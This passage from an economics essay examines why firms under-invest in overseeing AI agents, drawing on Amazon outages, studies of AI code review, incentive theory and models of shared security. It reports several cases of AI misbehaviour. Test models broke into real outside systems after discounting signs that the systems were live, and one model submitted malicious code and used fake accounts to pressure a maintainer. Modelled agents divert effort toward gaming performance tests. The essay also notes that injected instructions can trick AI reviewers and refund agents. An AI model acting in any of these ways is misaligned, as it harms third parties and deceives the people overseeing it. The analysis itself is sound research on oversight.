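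Amazon blamed user error, saying misconfigured access controls had caused the outage and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The two versions describe the cause differently, but they are compatible. An agent can delete a live system only if it, or the engineer running it, has permission to do so, and limiting access is part of oversight. Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers, as GeekWire points out, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions rather than the agent.

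NDTV, drawing on internal documents that Business Insider had obtained, reported that during an outage on March 2, Amazon's shopping site showed the wrong delivery times and lost about 120,000 orders. Q, an AI assistant for Amazon's engineers, contributed to the outage. On March 5, the site lost 6.3 million orders in another outage after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, which required two people to review an engineer's work before any change. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

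The Financial Times gave a different account of the new rules. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and quoted an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

Amazon said the report of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools was false. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The denial could be accurate even if the reported two-reviewer rule exists, because that rule covered all changes to critical systems, not just those made by engineers who use AI.

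Outsiders can't determine what caused each Amazon outage. The largest reported loss, on March 5, followed a skipped approval, and the documents as reported do not attribute it to AI. The case is better evidence of who does the extra work after an outage. Amazon added peer review after the December outage and reportedly required two reviewers after the March outages. If one reviewer had been enough before, the second doubled the reading time for every change, and that reading fell to colleagues who had not written the change.

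Pressure to use AI and bonuses tied to output can lengthen the queue further. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) stressed that the outcome matters most, whichever tools an engineer uses. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported the guidance as a warning that using more AI does not necessarily mean doing better work.

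### Slow learning and small losses

Firms may check agents' work thinly because they are slow to learn how much checking agents need, not because units are passing work to others. The fall in unreviewed agent changes that Agarwal and colleagues found fits this explanation, as does Amazon's addition of peer review after an outage. Cybersecurity Dive's report that 85% of the breached organisations in IBM's study planned to spend more on security tools and governance fits it too. But the developers in the Newman survey, at a company with widespread access to AI tools, were still struggling with reviews in the summer of 2026.

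If checks are thin because firms are slow to learn, they should improve everywhere as firms gain experience. If they are thin because review is free to the unit, they should improve only where the unit has to pay for reviewers' time. None of these studies compares units that pay for review with units that don't, so the evidence that reviewers are overloaded is stronger than the evidence for why.

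Another possibility is that losses are usually small. Herley pointed out that security experts tend to describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. If 0.37% of people fall victim to a fraud each year, the harm to a victim is about 270 times the average harm per person. Most agent incidents in the IBM survey took no more than four hours to contain, and nobody contacted Amazon about the December outage. If such cases are typical, light checking may be the right amount.

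The retailer should be careful with that argument, because a few large losses can make up most of the total. Even after $90,000 of oversight, its refund agent has a 2% chance of losing $5 million, so most years would pass without any sign of trouble. If losses really are small, it makes sense to review fewer things. In the Newman survey, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Such reviews take time and may catch little, which is wasteful whatever the size of the losses.

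### Whether AI can replace human reviewers

If people have too little time to review what agents produce, other agents could do it. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have already made mandatory human review redundant. Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and Monperrus argues that agents can do all of this more cheaply. Humans read plausible AI-written code, miss its subtle errors and approve it as a formality. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and they do not gain time for it when agents write more code.

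Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and bring in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky. Humans would still make decisions about new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. To reduce the risk that a reviewing agent misses a defect, the paper proposes requiring several different agents to agree. An agent may also overlook the same security flaws that a similar model wrote into the code, so Monperrus would leave security approval to models specialised in security. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a full defence against malicious instructions hidden in the code under review. It presents no new experiment.

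Yang, He and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether agents find the bugs that matter in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that change without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model five months older.

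The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. An AI reviewer working alone would therefore have missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers caught, but it would have flagged most of those that people found later. These results support adding AI review almost everywhere, but removing human review only where missing that fifth matters little.

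The agents did up to 25.5% worse on private code from a large company, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. A retailer's refund system is private code of this kind. The test also measured how many known bugs the agents found, not how much time people would spend on false alarms. Scores were rising fast, so the July 2026 figures probably understate what current models can do.

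*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a far lower figure for reviews of the instruction files that tell agents how to behave. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes as human reviewers, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the humans' 1,912 concerns. People often noticed that something was missing, while the AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and consistency.

The gap between 72% and 4% comes partly from what each test counted. For the lower figure, an AI reviewer had to raise the same concern as a person, though it might have made other good points. Yang and colleagues avoided using unfiltered human comments as the standard for this reason. Still, instruction files resemble the refund agent's own instructions more than ordinary code does. A security reviewer at the retailer would ask questions such as whether a refund rule is missing or out of date.

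Human reviewers do more than find faults. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers mostly commented on defects and improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations for the team instead, but acknowledges that informal conversations between colleagues could suffer.

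So far AI reviewers do not seem to have shortened the queue for human reviewers. In the Newman survey, 82% of developers had used AI for reviews, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet developers who had used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of reviews than developers who hadn't. This doesn't show that AI review made things worse, because developers with the longest queues may have been more likely to turn to AI.

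In 2025 GitHub, the largest site for open-source code, introduced an AI reviewer. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 project maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not. Those who adopted it then reviewed about 10% more pull requests (proposed code changes) and handled about 14% more comments on each. People submitted more changes at first and fewer later, while automated accounts kept submitting more. The effect may differ for AI agents inside a firm, because most of those accounts followed fixed rules rather than using language models, and maintainers chose whether to adopt the reviewer. Still, the result fits the shared-resource argument, since quicker feedback makes it more attractive to submit work that a person must still approve.

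Monperrus could reply that this supports removing the human reviewer. Both studies still required human review, so neither tested a system in which an agent can approve routine changes alone. Such a system would shorten the queue for human review, and it might be good enough for minor changes to a refund agent's wording.

The computing for AI review costs money too. In the Yang tests, greater reasoning effort raised one model's catch rate from 36% to 57% at about 23 times the cost. If the retailer paid for this from a central budget, customer service would again be using a resource it did not pay for, although the firm could buy more computing much faster than it could hire and train reviewers. A person would still have to check the largest refunds, because a message that tricks the refund agent may also trick an AI checker that reads it.

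## Why careful oversight is hard to observe and reward

The retailer's directors could order customer service to spend $90,000 on overseeing the refund agent and confirm that it did. But they couldn't tell from a completed form how carefully anyone checked the weekly sample of refunds. If the checkers skim, fraud won't fall as the directors expected.

### What a year without fraud reveals

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) works out how an employer should pay for effort it can't see. (Holmstrom calls the employer the principal and the employee the agent, a use of the word unrelated to AI agents.) The employee decides how much care to take, and the result depends on both that care and luck. An employer that could see the care would pay a set wage for the agreed amount and penalise anything less, but one that sees only the result has to base pay on it. A careful employee can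 then lose money through bad luck, and will want higher pay to accept that risk.

The best pay scheme satisfies

G′(x − s) / U′(s) = λ + μ·fₐ/f.

Here x is the result in dollars and s is the part the employee receives. G′ and U′ are the values that the employer and the employee place on one more dollar, and λ and μ are constants. f is the probability of the result, and fₐ is how much that probability changes if the employee takes slightly more care. Without the last term, the formula would only share the risk in the way that suits both parties. The last term raises pay after results that care makes more likely and lowers it after results that care makes less likely. The adjustment is larger when the result is stronger evidence about care.

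A year without fraud is weak evidence that the retailer's manager oversees the refund agent carefully. Suppose fraudsters succeed in 2% of years if the manager is careful and in 20% if the manager is careless. The careful manager then has a clean year 98% of the time and the careless one 80%. If the directors start out thinking the two equally likely, after one clean year they should put the chance that their manager is careful at 55%. They would need 15 clean years in a row to reach 95%. With a rarer fraud, where care cuts the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1%, they would need more than 300.

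An actual fraud would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that the manager was careless from 50% to 91%. So a scheme that pays for results has to rely mainly on a heavy penalty in the rare year when a fraud occurs, and a careful manager still has a 2% chance of being penalized.

### Forty hours to divide

Oversight also competes with work that is easy to measure. Suppose the head of customer service has 40 hours this week to divide between launching agents and overseeing them. The unit already runs several agents, so there is plenty to check. An hour spent launching another agent adds $1,000 to the unit's measured profit. An hour of oversight avoids $1,500 of later losses in other units' accounts. The head's bonus is 5% of the unit's measured profit, so an hour of launching adds $50 to it and an hour of oversight adds nothing.

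The manager therefore earns $50 for each hour spent launching and nothing for oversight, and so spends all 40 hours launching, for a bonus of $2,000. The firm gains $40,000 from those hours, but spending them on oversight would have saved it $60,000, so it is worse off by $500 an hour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a firm might pay no bonus. In their model, employees do a certain amount of work without extra pay and don't mind how they divide it. In one example, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate a house and can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the homeowner pays extra for speed, the builder puts all their attention into speed. With a flat fee, the builder is willing to divide their attention as the homeowner asks. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured part,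 the flat fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

A bonus for launching could still make sense if it led the manager to work longer without taking much time from oversight. For the retailer, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a positive bonus only if $1,000 is more than $1,500 times the hours of oversight lost for each extra hour of launching. An extra hour of launching must therefore take less than 40 minutes from oversight, but in a fixed 40-hour week it takes the full 60.

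Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence that firms weaken incentives in this way. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a strong bonus incentive would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else.

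### A bank that paid for volume

Lending is a closer test, because a bank sees the size of a loan at once and its quality only later. In 2005 one of the largest US commercial banks changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines more than 30,000 applications that over 130 officers handled in the two years around the change.

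The affected officers' salaries fell to 80% of their previous level, and they could earn a bonus that depended 50% on the dollars they lent, 25% on the number of loans and 25% on the speed of their decisions. The others stayed on fixed salaries. The bank chose the affected officers according to which of two personnel systems, left over from a merger, held their records. In the year before the change, the two groups' applications and loans did not differ significantly.

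The officers on bonuses made 31% more loans and 15% larger ones, and their default rate rose 24%. They had not attracted more or better applicants. Their loans looked as sound on paper as before, so Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that the officers had ignored unfavourable information missing from the file, such as doubts raised by an interview. The bank had tried to prevent this by withholding the bonus from anyone whose underwriting proved unsatisfactory in more than 5% of approvals, but a reviewer reading the file can't see a doubt that the officer never wrote down.

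The bank's statistical model also stopped reliably predicting defaults on the loans these officers made. A retailer could have the same problem if it judged its refund agents by warning signs from the years before it introduced the bonus.

This bonus discouraged care more than a plain share of profit would, because it directly rewarded fast decisions. Loan officers also differ from managers who launch software. Still, defaults rose even though the bank's managers had a formal quality check and a model for predicting defaults.

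### Weaker bonuses and paid oversight hours

Cutting the bonus from 5% to 1% does not change the manager's choice in the 40-hour example, because an hour of launching still earns the manager $10 and an hour of oversight earns nothing. The firm has to remove the bonus entirely, and then the manager has no reason to object to spending the week on oversight. The manager may work less without a bonus, but the firm is still better off if it gets at least 27 hours of oversight.

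Real employees are less driven by money than this. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had 206 Indian loan officers make 14,369 decisions on real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Officers who earned a bonus for every approval, good or bad, could have approved everything, but they approved about 79% of applications, compared with 71% under a mild incentive scheme. The researchers found signs that career concerns restrained them. If such concerns, or simple pride, make an hour of oversight worth $20 to the retailer's manager, a bonus below 2% is low enough.

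The retailer could also pay for oversight by the hour. At $60 an hour, a manager would earn more from overseeing agents than from launching them, and 40 hours of oversight would cost the retailer $2,400 and avoid $60,000 in losses. But the retailer would be paying for the hours managers log, whether or not they spend them on oversight. A manager who checks refunds for four minutes, logs an hour and spends the other 56 minutes launching agents would collect about $107 for that hour.

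In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a firm does best by giving easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker ones. The retailer could pay one person a bonus for launching agents and another a salary for overseeing them, so neither could gain by shifting time from one task to the other. The overseer would still have no particular reason to check carefully, and would depend on the launcher for much of the information about each agent. If the bonus worked, the launcher would also deploy new agents faster than one overseer could check them.

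A firm that can't reward careful oversight can instead restrict the work that competes with it for managers' time. The retailer might cap the number of agents a unit may launch each quarter, which would leave the manager more time for oversight. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the rigid rules of bureaucracies can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

### Pay held back until losses appear

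Another remedy is to hold back the bonus for some years and reduce it when losses appear. If the retailer deducted 5% of later losses, an hour of oversight would be worth $75 to the manager, more than the $50 for launching. This could work for small, frequent losses such as mistaken refunds.

Pay tied to losses makes people more careful when losses are common. In the Indian experiment, some loan officers earned money for each loan that performed and lost money for each one that defaulted. They were 11 percentage points less likely to approve bad loans than officers on the mild scheme, and their loans earned about $150 to $175 more each. But one in six applications was for a loan that had gone on to default, so the officers' pay reflected their care far more closely than managers' pay would if it depended on preventing a fraud that a careful manager suffers once in 50 years.

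When losses are rare and large, an employee also may not have enough to lose to make oversight worthwhile. Holmstrom's model includes this limit, since an employer can't make employees pay more than their wealth. Suppose an hour of oversight saves $1,500 on average by cutting the chance of a $5 million fraud by 0.03 percentage points. For that hour to be worth $50 to the manager, they must stand to lose about $167,000. A manager who launched agents for 50 weeks would have earned $100,000 in bonuses, and putting all of it at stake makes an hour of oversight worth only $30 to them. Putting two years of bonuses at stake raises that to $60, which is enough.

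The firm can also dismiss the manager, but only once. If a $5 million fraud would already lose the manager the job and all the held-back pay, the manager loses nothing more from a $50 million one. A firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes is in much the same position. To put more of the officers' own money at risk, Cole and colleagues gave them 200 rupees, about $4.50, which they could lose through bad decisions. The officers screened applications slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the stake was so small, this result is weak evidence about how people respond to the fear of losing a career.

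Losses may also surface after a manager has moved on. A refund agent may run well for a year or two before fraudsters learn how to trick it, and by then the manager who launched it may have won a promotion for the savings. If half of such losses surface only after the firm has paid the bonus, the manager needs about $333,000 at stake instead of $167,000. Delaying the bonus longer helps, but employees dislike waiting. In the Indian experiment, paying officers three months late cut their screening effort by 5% to 14%. The delay also reduced the harm from bonuses for volume, although the evidence for that is weaker. The experiment did not capture the main benefit of delaying pay, which is learning about losses first, because the researchers already knew which loans had defaulted.

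Banks provide the main field evidence on long delays in pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries made banks defer part of their bonuses. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) studies the UK's 2010 pay code. The risk that UK banks posed to the financial system rose less afterwards than the risk from other UK financial firms, as the regulators had intended. But more of the banks' chief executives left without being forced out. The code had several parts, so the study can't isolate the effect of deferral.

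Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) concluded on the Bank of England's staff blog that evidence on how pay rules affect bankers' behaviour was still limited after ten years. According to Fortune (2022), the Bank's study of pay at six major banks found some evidence that deferring bonuses had raised bankers' total pay, as one would expect if bankers want compensation for waiting. The UK has since relaxed its rules, under which some senior managers waited seven years for part of their bonuses. In October 2025 regulators replaced the different waiting periods with a single minimum of four years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

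Delaying pay for too long can even reduce care. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp modelled what happens when a regulator imposes a delay and the bank then chooses the rest of the contract. In their model, moderate delays reliably increased care only if the manager had a good enough alternative job, and stringent ones always backfired. A bank that has to pay more for each dollar of deferred incentive may choose to offer weaker incentives. The retailer, by contrast, would choose its own delay, so it could stop lengthening it once the extra pay cost more than the extra care was worth.

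### Better evidence of care

Instead of holding back pay and waiting for losses, the firm could collect better evidence of care during the work. Holmstrom proved that any additional signal about effort, however noisy, allows a better contract, as long as it is free and adds information beyond the result itself. To save money, an employer can check at random or only after a bad result.

For example, the retailer could slip ten refunds that it knows to be wrong into the weekly sample. Suppose a careful checker catches nine in ten of them and a careless one three in ten. With a pass mark of seven, either kind of checker would get the wrong result only about 1% of the time. If directors judged checkers only by whether frauds came to light, even 15 years without one would give them weaker evidence than this test.

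Good evidence also makes small penalties effective. The manager who faked an hour of oversight gained about $47 by launching agents in the remaining 56 minutes. If the firm checked one logged hour in 20 and could reliably spot a fake, a $950 fine would remove the gain, whereas a penalty for the fraud itself would have to be $167,000.

The AI agents can supply part of the record. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave coding agents ten small tasks, sometimes with an ordinary request and sometimes with written terms listing the evidence they had to return. In 30 paired comparisons, the written terms raised reviewers' average score for that evidence from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, while the agents used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 38% longer. Every agent described the remaining risks of its work when the instructions required it, and none did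 otherwise.

The reviewers were AI models. All 64 runs passed hidden tests with or without the extra demands, so the study is evidence of better reports but not of better work. A fuller report from the refund agent would make checking quicker but would not prove that anyone had read it, so the retailer would also need records of which refunds the checker opened and for how long.

A manager's account of the risks is less reliable. In the Indian experiment, officers also rated how risky each loan was. Those with bonuses for volume rated loans up to 0.3 standard deviations safer, even though the researchers had told them that the ratings would not affect their pay. If the retailer's manager earns a bonus for launching agents, somebody else should write the risk assessment.

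Tying pay to any measure of care can also distort the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. The retailer's checkers might likewise learn to recognise planted refunds and skim the rest, so the retailer would have to keep changing the planted refunds and make them resemble frauds it has suffered.

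## Losses that fall on other firms and the public

The retailer's directors can give orders to customer service, even if they can't easily see whether anyone follows them, but they have no such authority over the delivery company whose systems connect to theirs or the developer of the model behind the refund agent. When one company's agent harms another company, nobody has authority over both companies to weigh the first one's savings against the second one's losses.

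### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents between late July and early September. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had instructions describing a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed such incidents with their own models, CNN and The Indian Express reported. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. The institute says no harm resulted.

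The outside companies had no part in the tests and got none of the benefit, which was knowledge of what the models could do. The investigators were mostly the organisations that had made or tested the models. Anthropic assessed its own four incidents, and the UK institute examined the test it had run. An affected company may depend on whoever caused the incident to explain what happened. It also pays for its own response, such as finding out what the agent touched, changing passwords and perhaps warning customers, unless the tester reimburses it or a court orders the tester to.

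These incidents are poor evidence of how often ordinary agents harm outsiders, because the models were attempting cybersecurity tasks and the UK institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Ordinary agents can still impose the same kind of cost. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as an example of one firm's agents imposing costs on others.

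### Who pays for shared protection

The testers could have prevented each break-in by isolating the model, and the outside company could have done so by defending its systems better. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, who makes the effort in such situations depends on how the parties' efforts combine. In the total-effort case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many people build one city wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the least work anyone does, because attackers choose the lowest stretch of the wall. In the best-effort case, which Varian called "best shot", it depends on the most work anyone does, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

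Each party i chooses its effort xᵢ to maximise

P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ,

where P is the probability that the system works, vᵢ is what that is worth to the party, and cᵢ is its cost per unit of effort. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts.

Suppose two retailers can pay for a shared list of the wording that fraudsters use to trick refund agents, and the list improves with their total spending. Without the list, the larger retailer expects to lose $1 million a year and the smaller $250,000. Both losses fall with total spending along the same curve as the refund agent's. If each retailer had to pay for the list alone, the larger would spend $90,000 and the smaller $40,000. But once the larger has spent $90,000, another dollar would save the smaller only 25 cents, so the smaller pays nothing and uses the list anyway.

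Free riding costs little here, because the best total spending for the two is only about $102,000. It costs much more in a larger group. If ten retailers each expect to lose $1 million, the best total is about $306,000, but they spend only $90,000 between them, because each stops once another dollar would save it less than a dollar. Their combined spending and losses come to $1.09 million a year, compared with about $622,000 if they spent the best total.

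The work may also fall to a party that has to spend more to do it. In the total-effort and best-effort cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Suppose the model's developer could block a new trick for a tenth of what it would cost the retailer, but would lose only a hundredth as much from the fraud. The retailer's ratio is ten times higher, so the retailer does the work and spends ten times what the developer would have.

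The test incidents are close to the best-effort case, since the model could do harm only if both the testers' isolation and the outside company's defences failed. Correcting a setup error takes the testers little work, whereas the outside company has to defend itself against everyone. Varian concluded that whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost should face a fine equal to the others' losses. In these incidents, that was probably the testers.

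In the weakest-link case, by contrast, each retailer's loss depends on whichever spends less on protection. Suppose the two retailers share a customer login, so that a fraudster who takes over accounts at one can use them at the other. The smaller retailer stops at $40,000, and the larger gains nothing by spending more than that. The best amount for the two together would be about $69,000 each. This would save the larger retailer about $44,000 overall but cost the smaller about $11,000, so the larger could profitably pay the smaller to spend more.

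Two identical retailers wouldn't need such a payment, because each would want to spend $90,000 if the other did, and that is also the best amount for the pair. But if each expected the other to spend only $20,000, neither would gain by spending more, and they could get stuck at that level. If firms' costs differ, weakest-link protection also gets worse as more firms join, because the firm that finds protection most expensive sets the level for everyone.

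### Two firms that both leave a door open

A firm's partners can also reduce the value of its own protection. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. At the time, every airline except El Al loaded transferred bags without screening them.

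The retailer could have a similar problem with a delivery company whose agent reports lost parcels to the retailer's refund agent. The retailer can protect the refund agent against fraudsters who write to it directly, but a fraudster who takes over the delivery company's agent could send false reports through a trusted channel.

Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example fits this case if its amounts are read as thousands of dollars. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of losing $1 million through a direct attack. An unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of the same loss by passing an attack on. Protection costs $185,000 and stops direct attacks but not those that come through the partner. The table shows each firm's expected cost.

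| | Delivery company protects its agent | Delivery company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer protects its agent | $185,000 each | Retailer $285,000, delivery company $200,000 |
| Retailer does not | Retailer $200,000, delivery company $285,000 | $280,000 each |

If neither firm protects its agent, each expects to lose $280,000. If only the retailer protects its agent, it pays $185,000 and still expects to lose $100,000 through the delivery company, for a total of $285,000. So the retailer does nothing, and the delivery company does nothing for the same reason. If both paid for protection, each would be $95,000 better off, and neither would want to stop, because stopping would raise its expected cost from $185,000 to $200,000.

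Each firm's choice depends on the other's only when protection costs between $180,000 and $200,000. In that range, both firms buying it and neither buying it are stable outcomes. Below $180,000, each firm buys it whatever the other does. Between $200,000 and $280,000, each firm declines to buy it whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both bought it.

In the example, a fine of slightly more than $5,000 for being unprotected would be enough to make protection cheaper for each firm, and then neither would have to pay it. Kunreuther and Heal also suggested that a trade association could set a standard and let its members refuse transferred bags from airlines that didn't meet it. The retailer could likewise refuse to connect its agent to a partner that had no controls.

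When one break-in can spread to every connected firm, as a computer virus can, each additional unprotected partner makes protection worth less to the retailer. Protection is worth $180,000 with one unprotected partner and about $70,000 with ten. With 50, it is worth about $1,000, because the retailer would almost certainly suffer the loss anyway.

This result assumes that a second loss adds nothing to the first. That is true of a bomb that destroys a plane and roughly true of the theft of a whole customer database, but the losses from most refund frauds add up. If losses from direct attacks and from the partner were added together, protection would always be worth $200,000 to the retailer, however careless the delivery company was. The retailer could also do what El Al did and check what its partner sends, for example by comparing reports of lost parcels with tracking records.

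### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Even a firm that the law holds fully responsible may not bear the whole loss, because it can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies parties that can't pay in full what they legally owe. A firm in this position treats a disaster as if the damage were no larger than its assets.

Suppose a start-up runs refund agents for many shops, and a single successful trick would cost those shops $20 million. Without oversight, the chance of this happening is 20% a year, and spending on oversight reduces it along the same curve as before. The start-up is legally liable for all the harm, but it can pay only what it owns.

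| Start-up's assets | Its spending on oversight | Chance of the disaster each year | Expected loss it leaves to the shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $190,000 | 1% | $0 |
| $5 million | $90,000 | 2% | $300,000 |
| $1.25 million | $40,000 | 4% | $750,000 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $1,980,000 |

The start-up with $5 million behaves like a unit with a borne share of 25%. A firm can raise a unit's share by changing its accounting rules, but a court can't raise the start-up's share by awarding more money. If the disaster would cost $80 million, the best amount to spend on oversight would be $390,000, but the start-up would still spend $90,000.

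The extra oversight justified by this harm is small next to the harm itself, as with the externalities in Gordon and Loeb's later work. The start-up with $5 million ignores $15 million of possible harm, but counting it would raise the best amount for the start-up to spend on oversight by only $100,000.

Even a large company can run a risky service through a subsidiary that owns little, which limits what victims can recover to the subsidiary's assets. Some disasters would cause losses greater than a large company's total assets.

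The legal rule also affects a firm's incentives. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court requires. MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the two rules create different incentives when the injurer can't pay in full. Suppose the start-up has $10 million and a court would require $190,000 of oversight. Under strict liability it would spend about $131,000, because some of the harm would still fall on the shops. Under negligence it would spend the full $190,000, because doing so would free it from any claim and it would otherwise face a total expected cost of about $273,000.

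With less than $5 million, however, the start-up would find it cheaper to ignore the court's standard and risk losing everything. A negligence rule also requires the court to know how much oversight was enough and how much the start-up did. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considered the two other remedies named in the title, but noted that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of the activity.

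### Why checking might stop when liability disappears

A rich firm can ignore harm to others as easily as a poor one if nobody makes it pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies this to AI agents by asking which of their tasks people can afford to check. The cost of checking a task is

w × t / S,

where w is the checker's pay, t is the time until a mistake would come to light, and S is the checker's experience. A wrong refund may come to light in days, whereas a bad long-term contract may take years. The formula charges for the whole wait, not only for the minutes spent reading, because the checker remains answerable until the result is known.

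Experience lowers the cost of checking because experts can recognise a bad result early, but experts are also paid more. A checker with twice the experience and three times the pay costs 50% more per task. The model predicts that firms will use expert checkers mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm, as in medicine or finance.

Each firm sets a budget, B, which is the most it will pay to check a task. It checks only tasks that cost less than that, but may hand the others to agents anyway. In slightly simplified notation, the firm chooses B to minimise

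C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − k(B)) × N.

C(B) is what the firm spends on checking, and N is the amount of work its agents do. The share k(B) is how much of that work people can check within the budget, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, with 1 meaning perfectly. The loss ℓ is what each unit of unchecked, misdirected work costs the firm itself through courts, fines, insurance or damage to its reputation.

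More checking raises C(B) and lowers the rest of the expression. But ℓ multiplies the rest, so if ℓ is zero, the firm gains nothing from checking and chooses the smallest budget it can. For the same reason, a customer-service unit that bore 1% of the losses spent nothing on overseeing its refund agent. A larger ℓ or more agents would raise the budget, and better-behaved agents would lower it.

Firms in this model also free ride on each other's checking. One firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that others can use, so each firm bears the full cost of its own checking but gets only part of the benefit. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the cheaper unchecked work also drives out the checked work.

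The prediction that checking collapses when firms face no liability depends on a simplification. In the fuller formula for the firm's profit, checked work also adds to the output the firm sells, which gives it a reason to check even if nobody can sue, but the step that sets the budget leaves this reason out. The retailer would want to know if its agent was paying refunds at random, even if it faced no liability. It has much less reason to look for harm to outsiders, so the prediction is most plausible for such harm. The paper only sketches this part of the argument and leaves the full treatment to a later version.

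### Why firms might check too much

Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, starts with harm that the firm itself suffers. In the model, a firm gives an agent some computing capacity, A. The agent diverts an amount b to a task the owner doesn't want and uses the rest for useful work. A coding agent might, for example, put effort into passing performance tests without delivering the software the firm needs. The agent chooses b to maximise

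m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀).

Π is the firm's profit from the useful work, and m is the fraction of that profit people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The last term is the agent's reward from the unwanted task, where ψ sets the reward's weight and b₀ sets how quickly it declines. The agent's payoff therefore depends on profit as well as its score, perhaps because the firm's revenue pays for its computing.

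Price changes limit how much capacity such an agent diverts. If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives each agent more reason to do it. But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits all firms at once. Such a disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher chance of it makes useful work less attractive. Each owner treats the chance of disaster as given, since one firm's agents barely change it.

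Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make an undeserved score harder to get. Verification lowers ψ, so the agent diverts less capacity to the unwanted task. But if all firms buy more verification, useful production grows, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents return some capacity to the unwanted task. Each owner assumes wages will not change and so gets less than expected. Without a shared disaster to prevent, everyone would be better off if owners bought slightly less verification. With a shared disaster, the benefit of making it less likely may or may not outweigh the effect on wages, so owners could be buying too much or too little.

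Moving money from AI capacity to verification can reduce the risk of a shared disaster. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents divert about 37% of capacity to an unwanted task. If every firm cuts its capacity by about 4.5% and spends the savings on verification, the weight agents put on that task falls by about 10%. Useful work stays roughly the same, diverted capacity falls by about an eighth, and the welfare gain is equivalent to about 0.2% more consumption. These figures are approximations for a small change, and the gain exists only if diversion raises the risk of a shared disaster.

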